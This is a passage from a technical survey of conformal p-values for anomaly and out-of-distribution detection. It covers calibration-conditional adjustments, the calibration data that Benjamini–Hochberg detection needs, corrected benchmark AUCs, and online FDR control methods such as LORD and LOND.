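The limits depend only on n and δ, so a team can calculate them before it has a detector and store them in a lookup table. A higher original p-value never receives a lower adjusted one, so the adjustment doesn't change the order of the inputs. It does make a given original p-value weaker evidence that an input is out-of-distribution.

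For a fixed calibration set, the p-values of independent inliers don't depend on one another, so the original 1995 proof for BH applies. If the limits hold, BH applied to the adjusted p-values keeps the FDR for that calibration set at or below α. The adjusted p-values also work in any other procedure designed for independent p-values, including Fisher's test without its special correction.

### Four ways to set the limits

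Many lists of limits satisfy the condition, but they are tight in different places. Detection depends on small p-values, so a good list keeps bᵣ low for small r and can be loose elsewhere. Bates and colleagues compare four versions.

The DKWM version takes its name from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality, a standard bound on the error of an estimated distribution. It adds the same margin everywhere:

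bᵣ = r/n + √( log(2/δ) / (2n) ),

with a maximum of 1. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1 the margin is 0.039. That hardly matters for a p-value of 0.5 but overwhelms one of 0.001.

The Simes version uses a generalized form of the Simes inequality, with a whole number k that the user chooses:

bᵣ = 1 − δ^(1/k) · [ (n + 1 − r)(n − r)⋯(n + 2 − r − k) / ( n(n − 1)⋯(n − k + 1) ) ]^(1/k).

Each product has k factors, and bᵣ is 1 once r exceeds n − k + 1. With the recommended k = n/2, the smallest possible p-value is 1 − δ^(2/n), or roughly 2 log(1/δ)/n. This version raises large p-values, which no procedure would flag anyway, to 1 so that the small ones can stay low.

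The asymptotic version adds a margin that grows and shrinks with the natural variability of the rank:

bᵣ = r/n + c · √( r(n − r)/n ) / n.

The square root divided by n is the standard deviation of an estimated proportion, and c is the number of standard deviations to add. The value of c depends on n and δ and is about 3 for n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1. The formula comes from a limit theorem, so the guarantee is approximate for any finite calibration set.

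The Monte Carlo version takes the smaller of the Simes limit and an asymptotic limit with an adjustable parameter c. It chooses c by simulation, drawing many samples of n uniform numbers to find the value that makes the limits as low as possible while all of them still hold simultaneously with probability 1 − δ. This takes a few seconds for n = 10,000. The resulting limits have a finite-sample guarantee, match the Simes limits for the smallest p-values and stay close to the asymptotic limits for larger ones.

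The following values come from the three formulas, with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1.

| Ordinary p-value | Simes | Asymptotic | DKWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1001 (0.001) | 0.0046 | 0.004 | 0.040 |
| 25/1001 (0.025) | 0.038 | 0.040 | 0.064 |
| 100/1001 (0.100) | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.139 |
| 300/1001 (0.300) | 0.423 | 0.343 | 0.339 |

Bates and colleagues state in their text that the DKWM figure for the smallest p-value is above 0.1, but their formula gives 0.040, which doesn't change the conclusion. An adjusted p-value of 0.001 requires about 4,600 calibration examples with the Simes version and about 1.5 million with DKWM, compared with 999 for an unadjusted p-value.

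The best version depends on the purpose. As the calibration set grows, the asymptotic and DKWM margins shrink towards zero, but the Simes version with k = n/2 still inflates small p-values by about 39%. Fisher's test uses all the p-values, not just the smallest, and the Simes version makes it so conservative that it almost never rejects with large samples. Bates and colleagues note that their direct correction of Fisher's test can do better than any of the adjusted p-values when the batch is comparable in size to the calibration set.

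Song and colleagues later built another set of limits with a finite-sample guarantee. At n = 1,000, these limits were tighter over a broad range of ranks, which should allow somewhat more detections at the same δ.

A guarantee that covers every cut-off at once requires a lower cut-off for the same limit. In the earlier example, with a 5% limit and 1,000 calibration examples, a team with one fixed rule could flag inputs with ordinary p-values up to 0.041. With the Simes or asymptotic adjustment it can flag only those up to about 0.033, and with DKWM only those up to 0.011. A team that never changes its cut-off has no reason to use these stricter adjustments.

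The adjustment reduces detections more under BH, whose limit for the k-th smallest of m p-values is αk/m. With 1,000 calibration examples, 1,000 test inputs and α = 0.1, the smallest possible ordinary p-value, 1/1001, meets its limit only if BH flags at least ten inputs together. The Simes adjustment raises this minimum to 46, or to 92 with δ = 0.01. As Hennhöfer and Preisach note, a stricter δ can therefore exclude some ranks from BH, whatever the detector. If a batch had 20 obvious outliers and no other small p-values, BH would flag all 20 without the adjustment and none with it.

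### A hundred simulated teams

To see what individual users would experience, Bates and colleagues simulated 100 teams. Each team drew its own 1,000 training examples and 1,000 calibration examples and fitted a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data. Each team applied its alarm to 100 test sets of 1,000 inputs, a tenth of them outliers. The outliers came from the same mixture as the inliers but with larger random variation, and Bates and colleagues varied the size of this difference.

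The share of false flags, averaged over each team's 100 test sets, estimates the FDR for that team's own data. The nominal FDR was 10% and δ was 0.1.

With ordinary p-values, the FDR averaged over all teams stayed within 10%, as the theory predicts, but it exceeded 10% for more than a tenth of them. Adjusted p-values kept the FDR within 10% for at least 90% of teams. Ordinary p-values came close to this only when the calibration set was very large. The Monte Carlo and Simes versions detected slightly more outliers than the asymptotic one, and the choice of k in the Simes version made little difference.

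### The cost on real data

The same researchers also applied the Monte Carlo adjustment, with δ = 0.1, in their test of individual inputs from seven public data sets. The test used BH with Storey's correction at a nominal FDR of 20%. The table compares ordinary and adjusted p-values. A tenth of the training and calibration splits have an FDR above the 90th percentile shown.

| Data set | 90th percentile of FDR, ordinary | 90th percentile of FDR, adjusted | Outliers found, ordinary | Outliers found, adjusted |
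|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOI | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cover | 29.7% | 14.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Credit card fraud | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| KDDCup99 | 23.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| Digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |

With ordinary p-values, the 90th percentile was above 20% on six of the seven data sets. The adjustment brought it to 20% or below on every data set except the credit card data, where it was 20.2%.

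The adjustment barely reduces detections on Shuttle, but it removes more than three quarters of them on Digits. In a typical Digits batch with about 75 outliers, the system finds about 7 instead of 31. The 90th percentile of power across splits on Digits drops from 62.9% to 35.5%, which is below the average without the adjustment.

BH probably accounts for much of the difference. On Digits, the ordinary procedure flagged about 39 inputs per batch, with a cut-off near 0.01. The adjustment raises p-values at that level by about two thirds, which pushes many outliers over the cut-off. Each outlier that is no longer flagged lowers the cut-off, so more outliers are missed in turn. Most Shuttle outliers score so far above the inliers that their p-values can rise without crossing the cut-off.

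The protection is also stronger than necessary on average. With adjusted p-values, the mean FDR was 5.2% on Digits and 5.6% on Mammography, though up to 20% was allowed. The adjustment protects against the worst calibration sets, so it is stricter than users with a good set need.

The Python package nonconform, described by Hennhöfer and colleagues, offers the adjustment as an option but uses ordinary p-values by default. In 20 trials with δ = 0.1, the Simes, Monte Carlo and asymptotic versions all lowered the 90th percentile of the observed FDR, but they also reduced the share of outliers found. The trials used repeated resampling, with the same examples serving for both fitting and calibration. The proof by Bates and colleagues does not cover this, because it requires independent calibration examples that were not used in training. In 2012, Vovk left open whether methods that use all their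 data for both purposes could have a comparable guarantee.

### Corrected scores on benchmarks

Published comparisons of out-of-distribution detectors have the same weakness as a single hospital's alarm. They estimate each detector's false positive rate from one finite set of normal test images, so the estimate may be too low by chance. Novello and colleagues applied the adjustment to these estimates.

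Their method also uses the limits bᵣ to give an upper bound on the false positive rate of a raw score at every threshold simultaneously. An engineer can therefore plot the bound and choose a threshold after seeing the whole curve, without losing the guarantee.

The AUC is also the area under a curve that plots the share of outliers detected against the false positive rate. Novello and colleagues replace each estimated false positive rate with its upper bound, which moves the curve to the right and reduces the area. They call the result the conformal AUROC (AUROC is another name for the AUC). They apply the same correction to another common measure, the false positive rate at the threshold that detects 95% of outliers.

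The first test used OpenOOD, a benchmark of image classifiers, with 18 detection methods and δ = 0.01. In the first three rows below, the normal images come from CIFAR-10, and the outliers come from similar collections ("near") or very different ones ("far"). The last row uses ImageNet-200, which has 200 classes.

| Method and test | AUC | Corrected AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, CIFAR-10, near | 90.70% | 89.69% |
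| Softmax confidence, CIFAR-10, near | 87.68% | 86.56% |
| Nearest neighbours, CIFAR-10, far | 93.10% | 92.19% |
| Softmax confidence, ImageNet-200, near | 83.30% | 81.85% |

Most corrections are between one and two points. The false positive rate at 95% detection rises by about two points in most cases, for example from 34.5% to 36.7% for nearest neighbours on the near CIFAR-10 test. Requiring more confidence has little effect, as going from δ = 0.05 to δ = 0.01 lowers the corrected AUC of nearest neighbours on that test by 0.18 points.

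Novello and colleagues point out that the reported lead of a new method is often a fraction of a point, which is smaller than the correction. This is a good reason for caution about the absolute figures, but it does not show that the rankings are arbitrary, since sampling error may affect methods tested on the same images in similar ways. Testing whether one method beats another would require a bound on the difference between them. The correction also does not adjust the share of outliers detected, although that figure comes from a finite sample too.

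On ADBench, a collection of anomaly detection data sets that are often much smaller, the corrections were far larger at δ = 0.05. They lowered the AUC of a nearest-neighbour detector on the Vowels data from 0.97 to 0.77, and that of the isolation forest on the credit card data from 0.90 to 0.77. Differences of a few hundredths between detectors on such data sets are therefore poor evidence of how they will rank in use.

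A few of the ADBench figures look wrong. For one detector on the Musk data, the correction lowers an AUC of 1.00 to 0.22. A detector that ranks every outlier above every inlier should lose only about b₁ (the bound for the smallest rate), which is about 0.06 even with 100 inliers. On the Lymphography data, detectors with an AUC of 1.00 fell only to about 0.95. The Musk figure probably comes from how the software calculated the area when very few thresholds separated the two groups.

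### When the stronger guarantee is worth its cost

Someone with a fixed cut-off should nearly always use the exact Beta calculation, since it takes one line of code and lowers the cut-off only slightly. The choice is harder with BH, where the adjustment can reduce power by anywhere from 0.1 to more than 30 percentage points.

The consequences of false flags matter most. On Digits, a team that uses ordinary p-values and plans for an FDR of 20% has a one-in-ten risk of exceeding 26.6%. If a reviewer can dismiss a false flag in a minute, that risk is worth taking to find four times as many outliers. But if every flag stops a production line or delays a patient's treatment, and the team has promised a regulator a limit for this particular installation, the average guarantee does not support that promise. Novello and colleagues make the same case for certification, where a conservative estimate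 is more useful than a slightly more accurate one.

More normal data makes it easier to get both high confidence and small p-values. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 calibration examples cuts the spread of the false positive rate to about a third and lowers the smallest adjusted p-value tenfold. Reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles that p-value under the Simes version, so a team with plenty of normal examples can ask for high confidence with little loss in its ability to flag inputs. A team with 100 examples may be unable to flag anything even at δ = 0.1.

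Power has no matching guarantee. Hennhöfer and Preisach note that the same average power can come from calibration sets that all perform moderately or from a mixture of very good and very bad ones. An adjusted p-value limits the false flags that an unlucky set can cause, but it doesn't help a team whose set contains a few extreme scores, which make every outlier harder to flag.

The adjustment also does not help when the normal inputs change. In the chest X-ray study, the system flagged 59.4% of the genuine images from another collection. An unlucky calibration set cannot explain this, because with 3,000 calibration images, the false positive rate at the 5% level has a standard deviation of only 0.4 points under the Beta law.

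Even for the calibration set in hand, the rate remains an average over different kinds of inlier. Vovk's example is a 5% error rate that averages 10% for men and 0% for women. In the email experiment, the average error was 3.6% for legitimate messages and 9.1% for spam. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) starts from Vovk's simpler formula and uses Markov's inequality to limit how many inputs can have a high error. At most a tenth of inputs can have an error more than ten times the average. This is a weak assurance, because with an overall false positive rate of 6%, a type of scan that makes up a tenth of the normal inputs could have a rate of 60%.

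Vovk's remedy ranks each example only against calibration examples of its own kind. In the email experiment, this brought the two error rates to 5.1% and 5.2%. But it leaves fewer calibration examples for each category, and Vovk suggests keeping at least about 100 in a typical one. With 100 scans per type of scanner, the false positive rate at the 5% level has a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points for each type, compared with 0.7 for a single set of 1,000.

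## How much calibration data detection requires (from 2021)

A detector that never flags anything has a false discovery rate of zero, so a bound on that rate doesn't show that a detector is useful. A useful detector also needs power, which is the expected share of the outliers in a batch that it flags. No theorem can guarantee power in general, because outliers may score just like inliers. But the sizes of the calibration set and the batch limit the maximum possible power, and a team can calculate that maximum before training anything.

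### The smallest possible number of flags

No conformal p-value is below 1/(n + 1), and the BH limit for rank k is αk/m, so BH can flag k inputs only if

1/(n + 1) ≤ αk/m, or equivalently k ≥ m/(α(n + 1)).

For n = m = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the right-hand side is 9.99, so BH flags either no inputs or at least ten.

Hennhöfer and Preisach apply this to a perfect detector, which scores every outlier above every inlier. If the batch contains ten outliers, all ten have the minimum p-value of 1/1001. This is slightly below the limit for rank ten, 0.001, so BH always flags all ten and the power is one.

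Five outliers would have the same p-values, but five flags are too few. BH flags them only if some inliers also have very small p-values, most likely because at least five inliers outscore the whole calibration set. If the 1,000 calibration scores are pooled with the batch's 995 inlier scores, exchangeability makes every ordering equally likely. The top five scores must all come from the batch, and each does with probability about one half, which gives about 1/2⁵, or 1 in 32. The exact probability is 0.031, which includes rarer cases where BH's cutoff is above the smallest possible p-value. In all these cases, BH flags all five outliers and at least five inliers. Otherwise it flags no outliers, so the power is 0.031.

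A better detector cannot raise this figure. A perfect detector already gives every outlier the lowest possible p-value, and lowering an outlier's p-value never reduces the number of BH flags.

More calibration data can lower the ceiling. With five outliers, the ceiling falls from 3.1% at n = 1,000 to 2.4% at n = 1,100, because BH still requires ten flags and an inlier is less likely to outscore a larger calibration set. At n = 1,998, BH requires six flags, so one inlier must also outscore the calibration set, and the ceiling is 33.3%. One more calibration example reduces the requirement to five flags and raises the ceiling to 100%.

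### Getting below the minimum p-value

A team that is short of calibration data can randomise its p-values. If c of the n calibration scores are above the test score and none equals it, the randomised p-value is (c + U)/(n + 1), where U is a random number between 0 and 1 drawn separately for each input. This value can fall below 1/(n + 1), and BH still controls the FDR.

The gain can be large. In the example with five perfectly separated outliers, ordinary BH flags none of them if no inlier outscores the calibration set. Randomised BH has a 50% chance of flagging at least one, according to a formula in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, and when it flags any, it flags about two on average. But all five have the same rank, so chance decides which ones are flagged, and a second run with new random numbers may flag different ones or none.

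The guarantee no longer holds if the highest scores are given the smallest random numbers to make the choice less arbitrary. In a simulation with 19 calibration examples and 1,000 inputs, half of them outliers, doing this raised the FDR from 2.5% to 30.6% at a nominal level of 5%. BH made the same number of flags either way, but many inliers scored higher than the outliers and so received the smallest p-values.

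Randomising also adds no information about how inliers score. Another simulation tested inputs one at a time at the 5% level against a single set of 50 calibration scores. There, randomising raised the share of outliers flagged from 37.1% to 41.9%. The ideal p-value, which requires knowing the true distribution of inlier scores, flagged 44.1%. With a set of 500 calibration scores, ordinary and randomised p-values both flagged 46.5%.

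Storey's correction can also reduce the calibration data needed, again partly by chance. Hennhöfer and Preisach consider the batch with five outliers and set λ to 999/1001. In about a quarter of cases, no p-value exceeds λ. The estimated share of inliers then drops to one half, the BH level doubles to 0.2, and BH flags all five outliers. If the estimate also counts p-values equal to λ, this happens in only about an eighth of cases.

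### When conformal p-values do as well as ideal ones

Being able to flag something is a low bar. Mary and Roquain asked how large the calibration set must be for BH to find about as many outliers with conformal p-values as with ideal ones. Their answer depends on how many outliers are detectable. They count k outliers as detectable if BH with ideal p-values, run at the stricter level α/2, finds at least k of them with probability at least 1 − β. The boundary then lies near

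n ≈ m/(αk).

If BH with ideal p-values flags k inputs, its cut-off is at least αk/m, and the calibration set must be large enough to produce p-values that small.

Mary and Roquain prove a bound on each side. If n ≤ m/(4αk), then in the worst case the ideal p-values find more outliers with probability at least 1 − β − 2α. If n ≥ γm/k, the probability that ideal p-values find more, even at the slightly stricter level α(1 − η), is at most

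β + (1/2)^(3γ/γ* − 1), where γ* = 28 log 2 · (1 + η)/(αη²)

and η is a number between 0 and 1/2. The table gives the resulting sizes for m = 1,000 and α = 0.1. The last column uses η = 0.4 and γ = γ*, which makes the probability at most β + 1/4.

| Detectable outliers k | Provably too few in the worst case | Boundary m/(αk) | Provably enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 1,700,000 |
| 50 | 50 | 200 | 34,000 |

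The size that the proof shows to be sufficient is 170 times the boundary, so the proof alone would be a poor guide to how much data to collect. Mary and Roquain's simulations support the simple formula. They used m = 1,000 and α = 0.2, with 500 outliers in one setting (about 250 detectable) and ten stronger outliers in the other (about eight detectable). The formula predicts transitions at n = 20 and n = 625, respectively, and power approached that of the ideal p-values at around those sizes.

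A team rarely knows k. When a team has no firm expectation of its value, Mary and Roquain recommend the safe choice of n ≥ m/α. Marandon and colleagues restate the rule, replacing k with a number of flags that BH will reach with high probability.

Mary and Roquain show that when n is too small relative to m, no procedure that uses only the calibration and test scores can match the ideal p-values in both FDR and power for every distribution of scores. Their proof constructs two situations that are nearly impossible to tell apart using the data. Flagging inputs leads to a high FDR in one, while flagging nothing in the other misses an outlier that the ideal p-values would reveal.

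This result is about orders of magnitude. With α and η both 0.1, its bound is informative only when the number of calibration examples, n, is below about m/650, where m is the batch size. For a batch of 1,000, that means a single calibration example. The result also describes the worst case, so a small calibration set could still work when many outliers are detectable.

The galaxy search that prompted the work shows how much the number of detectable outliers matters. MUSE, an instrument on the Very Large Telescope in Chile, records images of 300 × 300 pixels at about 3,700 wavelengths, or more than 300 million data points. The paper's introduction gives about 3.3 million scores for each of the calibration set and the batch, but its detailed account gives 2.3 million calibration scores and 3.3 million candidates. At α = 0.2, the safe rule m/α would require 16.5 million calibration scores,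 far more than the astronomers had. Mary and Roquain judge from the data that perhaps 50 or more galaxies were fairly easy to detect, which lowers the requirement to 330,000. BH flagged 105 candidates, probably with close to the power it would have had with ideal p-values.

### Why AUC is a poor guide to power

Once the calibration set is large enough, power depends on how many outliers score in the extreme tail of the inlier distribution. AUC averages over all false positive rates, but BH uses only a small part of that range. In a batch of 1,000 with 50 outliers and α = 0.1, the BH threshold for the 50th smallest p-value is 0.005, so power depends on how many outliers score above about 99.5% of inliers.

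Hennhöfer and Preisach derive how strong the tail has to be. Let π₁ be the share of outliers in a large batch, and G(t) the share of outliers whose ideal p-value is at most t. The share of all inputs at or below t is then about (1 − π₁)t + π₁G(t). BH can use the cut-off t if this share is at least t/α, which rearranges to

G(t)/t ≥ 1 + (1/α − 1)/π₁.

With α = 0.1 and 5% outliers, the right-hand side is 181, so an outlier must be 181 times as likely as an inlier to fall below the cut-off. With 1% outliers, it must be 901 times as likely.

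To test the effect, they simulated four detectors in two pairs with equal AUC. Each simulation used 400 calibration sets of 1,000 examples and, for each set, 512 batches of 1,000 inputs with 5% outliers, at α = 0.1. The values in the middle column follow from the distributions they chose.

| AUC | Outliers scoring above 99.5% of inliers | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.8 | 26.6% | 9.6% |
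| 0.9 | 4.4% | 0.02% |
| 0.9 | 55.5% | 49.5% |

The two detectors with an AUC of 0.9 differ in power by almost 50 percentage points, and the weaker one finds far fewer outliers than the better detector with an AUC of 0.8. The weaker detector's outliers are at most nine times as likely as inliers to fall below any cut-off, far short of 181 times. More calibration data would not solve this, since even with ideal p-values its power was only 0.1%. For the strongest detector, ideal p-values raised power from 49.5% to 52.3%.

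### Luck in the calibration set and the batch

The same detector can have very different power with different calibration sets of the same size. In another simulation, inlier and outlier scores followed normal distributions far enough apart to give an AUC of 0.99. With 1,000 calibration examples and 20 outliers in a batch of 1,000, the average power was 43.1%, but a tenth of calibration sets gave less than about 10% and another tenth gave more than 70%. At this size the BH cut-off depends on the highest one or two calibration scores, so one unusually high score can prevent most of the outliers from being flagged.

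With ten outliers per batch, the probability of finding at least one was 12.8%, the same as the probability of finding at least half. Detection was nearly all or nothing because BH has to flag at least ten inputs here to flag any, so almost every outlier has to score higher than the entire calibration set.

Whether an input is flagged also depends on the rest of its batch. Hennhöfer and Preisach fixed one outlier and its p-value, with 2,500 calibration examples, and varied only the other inputs. BH flagged the outlier 74.5% of the time in a batch of 25 with no other outliers, but only 44.7% of the time in a batch of 250. For BH to flag a single input, its p-value must be at most 0.004 in the smaller batch, which allows up to nine calibration scores above the outlier's. In the larger batch the limit is 0.0004, so the outlier must score higher than all 2,500 calibration examples. Replacing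 nine of the larger batch's inliers with outliers raised the rate to 69.9%, because more small p-values loosen the cut-off for the whole batch.

### Eight real data sets

Hennhöfer and Preisach then tested three detectors on eight ADBench data sets. The detectors were an isolation forest, iNNE (which isolates unusual points using their nearest neighbours) and HBOS (which scores an input by how rare its feature values are in histograms of the training data). Each batch had 100 inputs, five of them outliers, and α was 0.1. The results are averages over ten random splits, with the detector refitted each time. For each data set, the table shows the detector with the highest AUC. The p-values in the last column use the Simes adjustment (δ = 0.1), which protects against an unlucky calibration set.

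| Data set | AUC | Outliers above 99.5% of inliers | Power, n = 100 | Power, n = 250 | Power, n = 2,000 | Adjusted, n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 0.998 | 97.8% | 0.8% | 72.2% | 95.8% | 65.9% |
| PageBlocks | 0.971 | 35.9% | 0.4% | 10.2% | 25.0% | 3.2% |
| Pendigits | 0.970 | 20.6% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.1% |
| Annthyroid | 0.939 | 25.2% | 1.0% | 3.6% | 12.1% | 0.8% |
| Mammography | 0.884 | 17.8% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 9.4% | 1.0% |
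| Satellite | 0.867 | 42.3% | 0.0% | 9.5% | 33.5% | 6.6% |
| Magic Gamma | 0.779 | 21.2% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 13.4% | 1.2% |
| Campaign | 0.773 | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 2.6% | 0.1% |

With 100 calibration examples, BH must flag at least ten inputs to flag any, and the batch has only five outliers, so the ceiling on power is 2.6% for any detector. The highest measured power among the 24 combinations of detector and data set was 4.3%, slightly above the ceiling, presumably because each figure averages a limited number of batches. With 250 calibration examples, the ceiling is 100%. Power on Shuttle rose to between 72% and 93%, depending on the detector, but did not exceed 11.8% on any other data set.

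At n = 2,000, the detector limits power. Power stayed below 15% for 17 of the 24 combinations, and doubling the calibration set from 1,000 to 2,000 changed it by no more than 3.3 percentage points. Changing the detector could have a much larger effect. On PageBlocks, iNNE found 25.0% of the outliers and HBOS found 3.2%. Across the 24 combinations, power had a rank correlation of 0.43 with AUC and 0.92 with the share of outliers scoring above 99.5% of inliers. AUC is much higher on Pendigits than on Satellite, but BH found eight times the share of outliers on Satellite.

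Outliers were harder to detect in larger batches on real data too. With one outlier per batch and 2,000 calibration examples, the median chance of detecting it fell from 33% in a batch of 10 to 9% in a batch of 100 with iNNE, from 28% to 7% with the isolation forest, and from 22% to 4% with HBOS.

These figures may overstate how well the method works. The researchers chose data sets on which the detectors could find at least some outliers, because the effects of calibration cannot be seen where the scores fail completely.

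### What protection against an unlucky set costs

Because the Simes adjustment raises the smallest possible p-value, it also raises the minimum number of inputs BH must flag if it flags any. Hennhöfer and Preisach tested this on batches of 1,000 with 50 outliers and an AUC of 0.98. With 1,000 calibration examples, ordinary p-values had an average power of 55.7%. The adjustment reduced this to 5.0% at δ = 0.2 and 0.1% at δ = 0.1. At δ = 0.1, BH needs 46 flags, so nearly all 50 outliers have to score higher than every calibration example. With 5,000 calibration examples and the same δ, BH needs only ten flags, and average power was 48.1%, compared with 60.8% without the adjustment.

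The adjustment did limit the FDR for individual calibration sets. At n = 1,000, that FDR exceeded 10% for 31% of sets with ordinary p-values and for at most 2% with adjusted ones. On the ADBench data with n = 2,000, the median share of calibration sets above the limit was 37% without the adjustment, and the share was at most 5% for every combination with it. But median power fell from 10.3% to 0.7%, and the detectors kept at least half of their power only on Shuttle. At n = 500, the median adjusted power was zero. A team with a few hundred normal examples and rare outliers probably won't have a working detector if it uses the stronger guarantee.

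### Checks before deployment

A team without labelled outliers can still find out whether its design rules out detection. It needs n, m, α and a guess at the share of outliers, π₁. The outliers can trigger BH by themselves only if their number, π₁m, reaches the minimum number of flags. For ordinary p-values this requires

n + 1 ≥ 1/(απ₁).

The batch size cancels, so a larger batch needs no more calibration data as long as the share of outliers stays the same. If the number of outliers is fixed instead, the amount needed grows with the batch size. The minimum calibration set sizes for α = 0.1 are as follows.

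| Share of outliers | Ordinary p-values | Simes adjustment, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 199 | about 920 |
| 1% | 999 | about 4,600 |
| 0.1% | 9,999 | about 46,000 |

If the calibration set is smaller than this, the team can calculate the exact maximum power without any data, because the calibration and inlier scores are randomly ordered. If the maximum is below the power it needs, the team must collect more normal examples, change the batches or accept a higher α. Improving the detector would not raise the maximum. The team has to make any change to the batches before it sees their p-values. If the calibration examples are weighted to correct for a shift in the inliers, the minimum p-value differs between inputs, and the team has to calculate it from the weights.

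The sizes in the table are minimums. At these sizes, only about one calibration score is expected beyond the cut-off, so power depends heavily on that score. With ten times as many examples, about ten scores are expected there, and the relative error of a p-value near the cut-off falls to roughly a third.

Passing these checks doesn't show that the detector will detect any outliers, because normal examples contain no information about where outliers will score. A team with some labelled outliers can measure how many score above the inlier quantile that matches its BH cut-off, but outliers in use may score differently from those it has collected.

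## Inputs that arrive one at a time (from 2021)

BH sorts all the p-values in a batch before it flags anything, but a payment processor must accept or refuse each payment as it comes in. The processor can compute each p-value at once because, as *A Conformal Selection Framework for Individual Treatment Beneficiaries with Auxiliary External Data* (2026) points out, the p-value depends only on the new input and the fixed calibration set. The difficulty is choosing a cut-off without seeing later inputs.

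With a fixed threshold, the share of flags that are false depends on how common outliers are. In the simulations of *Online Reliable Anomaly Detection via Neuromorphic Sensing and Communications* (2025), a fixed threshold exceeded the FDR target when anomalies were rare. A threshold adjusted using past flags always met the target, but it found fewer anomalies than the fixed threshold in the cases where the fixed threshold exceeded the target.

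### A budget for false flags

Online FDR control began with alpha-investing, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine proposed in 2008. The system starts with a small error budget. Every test uses up part of it, and every flag adds to it. Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, give the formula for a widely used descendant, LORD++ (LORD for short). It flags input t if its p-value is at most

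αₜ = s₀γₜ + (α − s₀)γₜ₋τ₁ + α(γₜ₋τ₂ + γₜ₋τ₃ + …).

Here α is the FDR limit, s₀ is the starting budget, and τ₁, τ₂, … are the times of the flags so far. The numbers γ₁, γ₂, … never increase and add up to 1. They spread the starting budget over future inputs. Each flag adds more budget, which is spread by the same sequence, restarted from γ₁.

The sum of the levels used so far is always at most α times the number of flags, or α if there are none. This sum estimates how many inliers the system has flagged, or overestimates it if some inputs were outliers. Dividing the sum by the number of flags gives an estimated FDP of at most α, much as in BH.

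For example, take α = 0.1, s₀ = 0.05 and γₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)), with 999 calibration examples.

| Input | p-value | Level αₜ | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.310 | 0.0250 | no |
| 2 | 0.640 | 0.0083 | no |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.0042 | yes |
| 4 | 0.450 | 0.0275 | no |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.0100 | yes |
| 6 | 0.120 | 0.0554 | no |

The level falls until the third input is flagged, which raises it again. Without that flag, the level for the fifth input would have been 0.0017, and the system would have missed that input.

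### When the level falls below the smallest p-value

A conformal p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), which is 0.001 here. Once the level αₜ is below that, the system can't flag any input, however strange. Only flags add to the budget, so the level keeps falling and the system never flags an input again. In the example, this happens from input 18 onwards unless the system flags another input first.

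The table shows how many inputs a new system can test before this happens if it flags none of them. The default sequence is the one Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021) use for LORD in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*. It is proportional to log t / (t·exp(√log t)), with log 2 replacing log t for the first input.

| Calibration examples | γₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)) | Default sequence | Limit for any sequence |
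|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 6 | 1 | 50 |
| 9,999 | 21 | about 20 | 500 |
| 99,999 | 70 | about 210 | 5,000 |

The last column follows from the budget alone. Before the first flag, the levels add up to at most s₀, so at most s₀(n + 1) of them can be 1/(n + 1) or higher. With n = 999, dividing the budget evenly over 50 inputs would reach this limit but leave nothing for the 51st.

Over a longer run, the system needs at least one flag for every α(n + 1) inputs tested at a usable level. This is the same ratio as in the batch feasibility condition, but here the flags also have to come early enough. Suppose 1% of inputs are outliers and the team has 9,999 calibration examples. The chance that at least one of the first 21 inputs is an outlier is 19%, so about four in five such systems would lose the ability to flag anything before their first outlier arrived.

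### One calibration set for the whole stream

The proofs for LORD also require each inlier's p-value to be valid given the past decisions that set its test level. A shared calibration set violates this condition because one false flag makes another more likely, and LORD raises the test level after a flag.

Positive dependence is enough to prove FDR control for BH but not for LORD. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (Fisher, 2021) proves FDR control under a form of PRDS, but only if each p-value is also valid given the past. Fisher also shows that a continuous p-value can meet this requirement only if it is independent of the information used to set its significance level or is needlessly conservative. These theorems don't cover LORD with conformal p-values, though they don't prove that it exceeds its FDR limit there either.

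An older rule, LOND, avoids the problem. Its level is αγₜ multiplied by one plus the number of earlier flags. *False Discovery Rate Control in Ordered Sequential Testing* (2026) gives a short proof that LOND controls the FDR under PRDS, because each inlier contributes at most αγₜ to the FDR. The proof covers conformal p-values with a shared calibration set, since they are PRDS on the inliers. LOND has less power late in the stream, because a flag raises the level but doesn't restart the sequence γₜ. In the example, LOND flags the third input but misses the fifth, whose p-value of 0.008 is above its level of 0.0067.

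To allow for arbitrary dependence among the p-values, LOND divides its level at time t by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t. The e-LOND method instead uses e-values, which are non-negative measures of evidence that average at most one for an inlier. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (2026) describes Xu and Ramdas's version, which builds the e-values from conformal p-values and controls the FDR. Each e-value is zero unless its p-value is below a LOND-type level, so a small calibration set limits this version too.

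Lu and colleagues remove the dependence by using feedback. If someone later establishes each input's true label, the system can add the labelled example to its calibration set. The p-values of inliers are then independent, as in the betting test for data streams, and the growing set also lowers the smallest possible p-value. When a reviewer confirms that an input was an outlier, the system also returns the level used to test it to the budget, because that test carried no risk of a false flag.

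Lu and colleagues prove control of the modified FDR (mFDR) for conformal p-values. The mFDR is the expected number of false flags divided by the expected number of flags, where the number of flags is counted as one if there are none. It can differ from the FDR when a few streams produce most of the flags.

### Rare anomalies in time series

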